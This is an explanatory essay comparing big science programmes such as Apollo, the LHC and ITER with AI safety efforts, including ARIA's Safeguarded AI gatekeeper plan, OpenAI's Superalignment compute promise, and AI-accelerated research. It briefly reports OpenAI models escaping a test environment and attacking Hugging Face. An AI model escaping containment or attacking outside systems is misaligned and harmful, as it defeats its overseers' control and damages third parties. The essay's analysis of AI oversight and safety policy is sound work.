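The United States cancelled its largest physics project, the Superconducting Super Collider, in one vote. The collider was to be a particle accelerator in Texas with a ring 87 kilometres around. When President Reagan approved it in 1987, the Department of Energy expected it to cost about $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was above $11 billion.

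The department had counted on other countries to contribute well over a billion dollars. But American officials had already chosen the design and the site, and had presented the machine at home as a way to restore American leadership in physics, so foreign governments had little reason to pay for it. European countries were planning their own collider, Japan never committed, and India pledged only $50 million.

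Congress and the promised partners were each waiting for the other to commit. Members of Congress asked why taxpayers should keep paying when the partners had not appeared, and the partners could see that Congress might stop the project at any time. The House of Representatives voted to end it in 1992, but the Senate rescued it. Congress cancelled it for good in October 1993, even though the builders had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

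The collider fits Flyvbjerg's pattern of low early estimates, but the overrun alone doesn't explain its cancellation, since many projects go further over budget and survive. It also had no binding commitments from other countries. A treaty like ITER's would have made foreign contributions more reliable and given Congress a diplomatic reason to continue, but negotiating the site, the design and the division of work would have delayed the start.

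### Programmes that finished

Four well-known programmes reached their goals. The table sets them beside the two above, with costs in the money of the time.

| Programme | Members | Who had authority | Cost | Duration | What counted as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States, with British and Canadian help | A US Army general | About $2 billion | 1942–1945 | A working atomic bomb |
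| Apollo | United States | NASA, under the president | About $25 billion | 1961–1969 | Astronauts on the Moon and safely home before 1970 |
| Large Hadron Collider | About 20 CERN member states, plus outside contributors | CERN's management, under a council of members | About 5 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator | 1994–2009 | Proton collisions that could find or rule out the Higgs boson |
| Smallpox eradication | All countries with the disease, plus donors | National governments, with the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinating | About $300 million | 1967–1977, certified in 1979 | No natural cases anywhere after two years of searching |
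| ITER | Seven members | A council of members | €25.8 billion for Europe's part alone | 2007–2039 (planned) | Ten times as much fusion power as heating |
| Superconducting Super Collider | United States | Department of Energy, subject to yearly votes in Congress | About $2 billion spent | 1987–1993 | Never reached |

The Manhattan Project had the most concentrated authority. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and answered to a very small committee. The War Department hid the spending in its own budget, and only a few leaders in Congress knew what it was for. Groves had priority for scarce materials. Most of the money went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which production method would work, so he built plants for several at once. Seven governments with equal votes would probably have argued for years over which method to choose.

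This authority also let the project change direction quickly. In the summer of 1944, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that their planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work. Within weeks the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had reorganised the laboratory around a different design. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and materials, but neither could delay the project.

Even so, the Manhattan Project did not keep to its budget. At the end of 1942 its planners expected to need roughly half a billion dollars, about a quarter of the final cost. It also came too late for the purpose that had led many of its scientists to join, since Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. Flyvbjerg's criteria would count it as a failure on cost, although it did what its managers had set out to do.

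NASA had to ask Congress openly for Apollo's funding every year. President Kennedy had set a goal that anyone could check and a deadline for it, and competition with the Soviet Union kept up political support even after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's head, James Webb, had also given Congress an estimate of $20 billion, far above what his staff suggested, so the final cost of about $25 billion was a modest overrun. In 1963 Kennedy proposed going to the Moon jointly with the Soviet Union. Congress responded by barring NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

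A programme with a clear goal can also lose support once it meets that goal. After astronauts landed on the Moon, NASA's budget fell further and it cancelled the last three planned landings. Apollo had already achieved its main goal, but a safety programme would still need funding after the technical work was done, while people adopted the result.

The Large Hadron Collider is the best comparison with ITER because CERN, which built it, also has many member states. Since the 1950s, CERN has collected most of its money in cash, in proportion to national income, and placed contracts itself. It also votes by majority on many questions that ITER's members settle unanimously. CERN had already built several accelerators before the collider, and it reused the 27-kilometre tunnel of the previous one. Most of the ring consists of 1,232 nearly identical magnets, which three companies built to CERN's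 design. Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend both using experienced teams and building large projects from small, repeated parts.

CERN still had trouble finishing the Large Hadron Collider. Its members argued over who should pay before they approved the collider in 1994, and a 2001 review found that it would cost about a fifth more than expected. CERN had to borrow, cut other research and postpone the start. An electrical fault then stopped the collider nine days after its first beam in September 2008, and proton collisions began only in November 2009. But the members kept paying, and in 2012 physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

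### Is one authority enough?

In these cases, having one body control money and design seems to help more than having few partners. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though it belonged to one country, while CERN finished the Large Hadron Collider with about twenty member states. The Soviet attempt to land on the Moon fits this pattern. The Soviet government could command resources without a parliament's approval, but rival design bureaus competed for control and two leading engineers quarrelled over the engines. All four launches of the N1 Moon rocket failed.

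The smallpox eradication programme had a clear end point, and it succeeded even though the WHO needed every infected country to take part and could not order any government to do so. The WHO's members adopted the goal in 1959 and then gave it little money, so progress was slow. In 1966 they narrowly approved a budget of $2.4 million a year, and an intensified campaign began in January 1967 under the American doctor Donald Henderson. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

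Money clearly mattered here, since the members had held the same goal for years without it. But several features of the disease made the money effective. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of a vaccine that survives heat gives lasting protection. Health workers also found that they could stop the virus from spreading by finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it, even where many others had no protection.

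The incentives were favourable too. Every infected country wanted to be rid of smallpox, and every other country wanted to stop paying for vaccination and border checks. Some governments were slow, mostly because they had other priorities or weak health services, and Ethiopia started its campaign only in 1971. Donors could help these weakest links by sending vaccine, vehicles and staff. A developer that expects to profit from a dangerous technology is also a weak link, but extra staff would not make it willing to cooperate.

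### The failures that nobody cites

People who propose a new Manhattan Project or a new Apollo are choosing from the programmes that worked. Suppose governments launch 100 ambitious programmes and 20 succeed. If people remember 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and 8 failures, so the success rate will look like 69 per cent instead of 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who remembers a larger share of the successes than of the failures will overestimate the success rate.

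Some less famous programmes resembled the successful ones but did not meet their goals. The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. The goal was as clear as in the WHO's smallpox campaign, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide and no good vaccine existed. A campaign against polio began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, but the virus was still circulating 25 years after that date. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on developing a nuclear-powered aircraft but never flew one.

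Flyvbjerg and his colleagues tried to collect enough successful megaprojects for a statistical study and could not find them. Comparing a handful of famous programmes calls for even more caution, because almost any explanation can be made to fit a table of six programmes with at least six differences between them.

The successful programmes also started with much of the basic science already known. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project began, Apollo's engineers needed no new physics, and doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox since 1796. These programmes still faced hard problems, but their planners could say roughly what a solution would look like. Van Merwijk had doubts about a crash programme for safe AI because there was no such roadmap. Concentrated authority helps most when planners know what to build, or have a few candidates to try in parallel,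 and less when they still have to work out what to build.

None of the successful technical projects depended on other countries limiting their own efforts. The Manhattan Project needed only to produce a bomb, whatever Germany did, and Soviet progress in space made Congress more willing to fund Apollo. The Large Hadron Collider would have found the Higgs boson however many colliders other countries had built. Managers could concentrate on their own work, because the project was complete once what they were building worked. Smallpox eradication did depend on what other countries did, but it didn't require any government to give up anything it valued except the virus itself, which the Soviet Union secretly developed as a weapon.

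## What happened to AI safety programmes that had money?

The Apollo programme was finished once its astronauts were home, but an AI safety programme also needs other developers to adopt its results. Two such programmes started in the 2020s with substantial resources. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which grew out of a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple. The AI company OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem its Superalignment team was set up to solve, but disbanded the team after ten months. ARIA's programme is still running, but its purpose has changed.

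### Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple published the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, under his online name, davidad. He asked how to build an AI system that could help end the most dangerous period of AI development without creating worse dangers. He proposed separating three jobs: describing the world and what people want, planning from those descriptions, and acting in real time.

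The work would start with a formal model of the world, precise enough for a computer to reason about. AI systems a little short of human-level generality would draft the model from existing science, and people would check it line by line. Governments, companies and other stakeholders would then agree on safety requirements in the same formal language. Most of these would be prohibitions, which are easier to write than a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie, whose 2023 explainer Dalrymple proofread, give his example that you can protect people's hearing without understanding music, by keeping sound below 80 decibels.

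Next, developers would train an AI policy, a rule for choosing actions, inside the model. A checking program would try to prove that the policy meets the requirements. If the program succeeded, people would examine the policy with other safety methods and deploy it for a limited time. The main policy might run for a week and the narrower AI agents under it for a minute each. People could then delete the policy and repeat the earlier steps.

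Nobody can write a perfect model of the world, so Dalrymple proposed using a set of models and requiring the policy to be safe in all of them. If M is the set and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm, the proof has to show that

P(harm | policy, m) ≤ ε for every model m in M

Suppose ε is 1 per cent and there are three models. Policy A has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm in two of them and a 2 per cent chance in the third. Policy B has a 0.9 per cent chance in each. A is safer on average, but only B passes, because A exceeds the limit in the third model, which might be the accurate one. The proof doesn't cover a world that none of the models resembles, so the method depends on the set of models being broad enough.

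Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. That is hard to believe without knowing better how much the model must contain. Kolly and Segerie note that computers cannot feasibly simulate even one room from the molecular level up, and that nobody knows how much of human civilisation the model would need to cover. One reader who replied to them found the idea that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider very implausible. CERN had also built several accelerators before the collider, but nobody had built anything like Dalrymple's model.

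### A plan that needed everyone at once

The explainer includes a roadmap, which assumes that everything happens as fast as possible:

| Stage | Target date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and small demonstrations |
| First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI companies |
| Commitments from laboratories | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal agreement to invest more in the plan together |
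| International consortium | 2029 | Countries and companies building the system jointly |

The roadmap describes the laboratories' agreement as the critical step. The consortium had to look credible by 2029 so that people who wanted faster AI progress would not see it as a slowdown. Discussions were to start in 2024, which left five years. ITER took 22 years to go from the first idea to a treaty in force, even though none of its members had to stop building a profitable competing product.

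Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major laboratories would need to stop developing larger AI models for at least a year; a slow simulation would require a longer pause. The plan also needs AI that is nearly able to do everything people can, because only such systems could help write the plan's model quickly enough. Most of the work could therefore start only when the danger was already close. Kolly and Segerie warned that the plan could fail rapidly if general AI came early or the laboratories did not all agree.

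They also objected that many parts had to succeed together. Dalrymple's plan rests on four main hypotheses, about the world model, the safety requirements, the proofs and the time limits. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all four would hold with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. If the laboratories then had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan's chance of success would be about 20 per cent. Research that removed every technical doubt would raise this only to 50 per cent. These percentages are invented, but with any figures, money spent on the science cannot raise the plan's chance of success above the chance that the laboratories agree.

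Dalrymple had reasons to think agreement was possible. He expected decision-makers to be more willing to join a coalition if they knew in advance how its members would share control of the result. Different laboratories were also good at different parts of the work, so each could contribute something, as countries did to the International Space Station. But dividing the ITER machine among its partners caused many of its delays. The members would also have had to agree on who counted as a stakeholder and how much weight to give countries, religions, companies or people not yet born.

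In a later review of Kolly and Segerie's explainer, one of the two praised Dalrymple for building coalitions but thought the plan would probably not be ready in time. After two years there was still no simple public demonstration, such as a version that worked in a video game. The reviewer also called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected. Politicians were not seriously considering a "CERN for AI", which the reviewer thought was a problem for every other plan too.

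### How events overtook Safeguarded AI

By then Dalrymple was running Safeguarded AI at ARIA. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post saying that the new programme had made the post largely outdated, though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, gives the budget as £59 million. That is one or two per cent of what the Large Hadron Collider's accelerator cost, so ARIA was paying for a demonstration rather than the whole plan.

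The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. This demonstration was meant to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposed actions before anyone relies on them. ARIA divided the work into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. It reserved £18 million for a single non-profit to do the machine learning, and funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals.

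ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought ordinary AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed to the cancellation during a call soon afterwards.

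ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in energy and other physical systems, and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but now thought this hope was mistaken. A gatekeeper can't protect people from dangerous AI if users can reach an equally powerful model without going through it.

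Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA changed the programme because AI had advanced faster than it expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools, which it will release openly, even though AI companies may also use them to train better models.

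AI developed outside the Safeguarded AI programme improved faster than the programme's directors had expected. In the timing condition, T was shorter than they had assumed. ARIA did not run out of money, and nobody blocked the programme or used its unfinished results to get ahead. The same progress in AI also shortened N, since AI agents can now do much of the modelling and proof work that the programme needs. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software, which would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

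However, faster proofs would not have produced an international agreement, and Ammann's second reason is why the programme's purpose changed. A gatekeeper for powerful AI works only if AI developers use it, while verified software can protect an electricity company whatever those developers decide. By turning to cybersecurity, ARIA gave up the part of the plan that depended most on other people's consent and kept a part that can help one user at a time.

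There is good evidence that the narrower goal is achievable. In an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, formally verified software survived sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, new teams will build verified security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Success would reduce the damage that a careless developer's AI could do through insecure software, but it would not stop that developer from building the AI.

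### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

OpenAI's programme depended much less on outside agreement. On 5 July 2023, the company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, were to run the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. They aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years.

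OpenAI also planned to share the results widely and to help make other companies' models safe. The research was therefore close to a best-shot good, and OpenAI could pay for it alone, without a treaty or foreign partners. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips for training and running AI models.

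In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then dissolved their team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Its compute came from the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, they routinely turned down the team's requests for more.

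Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because some feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is well supported. Its cause is less certain. Five sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. The sources said that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share of compute.

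OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation and, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. This is reasonable, since safety researchers who work alongside a model's builders may find it easier to change the model. But the reorganisation also left no separate team to ask what had happened to a promised budget.

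### Having resources and being bound to share them

The team ran short of computing power even though OpenAI was already buying it on an enormous scale. It had to compete for chips with the rest of the company, because a chip running an alignment experiment can't train the next product at the same time. The promise was supposed to settle in advance how the chips would be divided, but it was too vague to do so.

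One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, and described several possible interpretations. In the table below, 100 units represent the computing that the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do in a year. The last row illustrates the source's third interpretation with round numbers.

| Reading of the promise | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Due after ten months |
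|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 a year | 20 | About 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 a year | 5 | About 4 |
| Mostly in the final year | 1 a year | 17 | About 1 |

If the first reading is right, OpenAI was far behind on its promise when it closed the Superalignment team. If the third is right, it could hardly have broken the promise before the fourth year, which began in July 2026, more than two years after the team closed. In its announcement, OpenAI also committed the compute to solving the problem, not to the team alone, and said that many teams would contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

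The promised compute would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would have used 800 in the fourth. Even on the most generous reading of the promise, the team would have received 20 units that year, or 2.5 per cent.

To be binding, OpenAI's commitment would have needed an agreed way to measure the promised share, a schedule, and someone outside the company's management who could check delivery and penalise a shortfall. ITER's system of agreed values and verified milestones provides the first two and part of the third. OpenAI's announcement had none of them, so a larger promise in the same form would have been just as easy to ignore.

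Binding a budget also has a drawback. If ARIA had been legally obliged to spend £18 million on machine learning, it would have paid for abilities that Dalrymple expected AI companies to produce anyway. A funder can avoid this by committing the total and the purpose but leaving the method open. ARIA did roughly that, keeping the £18 million in the programme when the plan changed.

### What OpenAI has put in its place

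OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since 2024. In September 2024 it created a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that general AI benefits everyone. This was a different job from Superalignment's, despite the similar name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams.

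In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times reported in August that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI added that the leaders of this work all report to Jain.

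OpenAI now spends a great deal of compute on safety. In August 2026 it said that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring covers models that OpenAI is already training or using, whereas the matching figure from 2023 was for Superalignment, which was meant to find ways of controlling much more capable models. Monitoring is probably also easier to protect from budget cuts, because the company needs it to keep its current work under control. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

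OpenAI has since started to make its safety work easier for others to check. In September 2026, during the second of two pauses in its training that year, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI had that kind of access when the Superalignment team was asking for chips. But the assessors are examining the models and their safeguards, so they may not be able to tell whether a research team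 is getting the compute it was promised.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further and argued, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards would require OpenAI's competitors to agree, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had hoped to solve the problem with its own researchers and give everyone else the answer.

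## How long does it take for a dangerous technology to spread?

How many developers a safety standard must reach depends on how fast the technology spreads, and so does the date when the first careless developer can build the technology. If a careful leader is two years from building it and a careless follower is six months behind, T in the timing condition is two and a half years.

### What set the pace of nuclear spread

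A dangerous technology spreads faster when it is cheap to build, requires no scarce resources, and relies on skills and methods that many people already have. Others also have to want it. All of these factors affected the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Country | Full-scale effort began | First test | Years of work | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | 3 | – |
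| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | October 1952 | 6 | 7 |
| France | 1954 | February 1960 | 5 | 15 |
| China | 1955 | October 1964 | 10 | 19 |

The starting dates are approximate because governments often decided in stages, but France and China each committed to a bomb only about nine years into their lag, a delay that came from politics and money. The rest of the lag was working time, which did not shrink as the technology became familiar. Every later country knew that a bomb was possible, and some had help from spies or allies, yet they all took longer than the Americans.

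The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb was getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically. Enriching uranium means sorting atoms that differ in weight by just over 1 per cent. China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested its first bomb nine months later. Designing a bomb was easier. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design one from published sources, and its experts concluded that the design would have worked.

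Governments could also control the supply of scarce nuclear material. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the post-1945 system as essentially an export cartel, which supplies nuclear material for energy and denies it to states that want weapons. A reader who had worked on the non-proliferation agreements replied that governments lost this control long ago, since nine countries now have the bomb. But nine is a small number after eight decades, and far more countries have the physicists and the money. Some of them, including Japan and Germany, have chosen not to build one.

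Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips, and people can copy trained models and technical knowledge without limit. Demand for AI is also much wider than demand for nuclear weapons, which only governments have seriously tried to build. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many customers as possible.

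### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure lag in AI by taking the best score that any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) has reached on a test and finding when the leading closed model first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this kind of comparison on 3 December 2026 and found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

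Estimates of how long it takes depend on the test. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) showed that the gap on one popular index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin gave this forecast little weight because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka still found a gap of three months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

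Tests of dangerous abilities matter most for a safety programme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has an index of cybersecurity skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the same figure for the current gap in October. This gap is about twice Raschka's figure, so general scores may understate how far followers lag in cybersecurity.

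Open-weight models then spread further as smaller ones improve. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models a consumer graphics card can run are a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, an ability that only the richest companies have today could be on home computers by the end of next year.

Reports on China often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage of a score, which can sound much smaller than the same gap in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Suppose the leading American model scores 100 on a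 test and the leading Chinese model scores 97. If American developers took five months to get from 97 to 100, the 3 per cent gap is also a five-month gap.

All these estimates probably understate the real lead, because they count from a model's public release, and developers have their best models for some time before that. But the leading developers are very close to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch AI's general index, with Google the closest it had been to them since February. If the careless developer were one of those three, there would be almost no lag.

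### The cost of using AI and the cost of training it

The cost of running an existing AI model is falling extremely fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price for reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

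Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too. Part of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins instead of better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

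Training creates the model in the first place, and the cost of training to a fixed level has fallen more slowly. Pilz and colleagues give several historical figures from which a yearly rate can be worked out:

- Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.
- OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price, which is about 3.2-fold a year.
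- Better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Together these give 2<sup>12/9</sup> × 2<sup>12/24</sup> ≈ 3.6-fold a year.

These figures stop in 2022, and two of them are about image recognition, so today's rate may be different, and could well be higher if AI now speeds up research on algorithms. At 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $290 million in a year and $23 million in three years. Mistakenly applying the 13-fold figure to training would put the three-year cost at less than half a million dollars.

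As long as the leaders keep their models' parameters private, a careless developer has to pay for training. Once anyone publishes the parameters of an equally capable model, the careless developer only has to pay to run it. Pilz and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible, since the original developer can no longer set rules for users or withdraw the model.

### Why the leader sees the danger first

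Falling training costs help the richest developers as well as the poorest, because of the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. The table below applies the 3.5-fold rate to three invented developers with constant budgets. It shows what each developer would have to spend now to get the result that its budget will buy later.

| Budget per training run | Today | After 1.8 years | After 3.7 years |
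|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

If a dangerous ability appears in any model that would cost $1 billion to train today, the largest developer has it now, the second gets it in 1.8 years, and the third in 3.7. By then the largest developer still has the same lead, but all three can build the dangerous model. T depends on when a careless developer reaches a fixed threshold, and the leader doesn't postpone that date by doubling its own budget.

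Leading AI companies have increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The best models have therefore become more expensive, even though any given level of performance has become cheaper to reach. A bigger budget stops being an advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, because the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up.

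The leader can use its head start to test its models, warn governments and build defences. In cybersecurity, for example, it could use its model to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. At the current gap, defenders have six or seven months to find and fix the flaws and get people to install the fixes. In biotechnology, the same lead may help much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very capable protein model, it may not be easy to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

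The leader also can't start preparing until it notices the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some abilities may become apparent only after release, when malicious users have them too. A leader with a six-month lead that takes two months to recognise a dangerous ability has four months left to prepare.

### Faster research makes a lead shorter

AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, which may be changing how long a lead lasts. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on performance, computing and staffing and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. METR tentatively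 attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. That may mean earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and open-ended work may not have sped up as much.

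Faster research shortens a lead because a lead is really an amount of progress. Suppose a leader is ahead by what used to be six months' work, so one unit is a month's progress at the old pace:

| Who speeds up | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 units |
| Both, to twice the old pace | 3 months | 6 units |
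| Only the leader, to twice the old pace | 6 months | 12 units |

If the leader and the followers both go twice as fast, defenders have half as long to prepare for each new ability. At METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, defenders would have a little over four months instead of six. If only the leader goes twice as fast, defenders keep their six months but have twice as many new abilities to prepare for. Measurements like Raschka's therefore need careful interpretation, because a lag that shrinks in days may mean that the followers are catching up, or only that everyone is moving faster.

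AI can speed up defensive work too, and if it sped up everything equally, three months would be enough for work that used to take six. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the speedup may be uneven. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety research may be harder to automate. Governments and other institutions may also take as long as ever to understand and respond to a new technology. In the timing condition, faster research shortens T and parts of N but may leave A, the time for adoption, almost unchanged.

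METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, less than a year away. That is a large extrapolation from about a year of data, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

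Even a company that watches for acceleration can be slow to act on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But the review finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much scarce chips and secret methods can slow it

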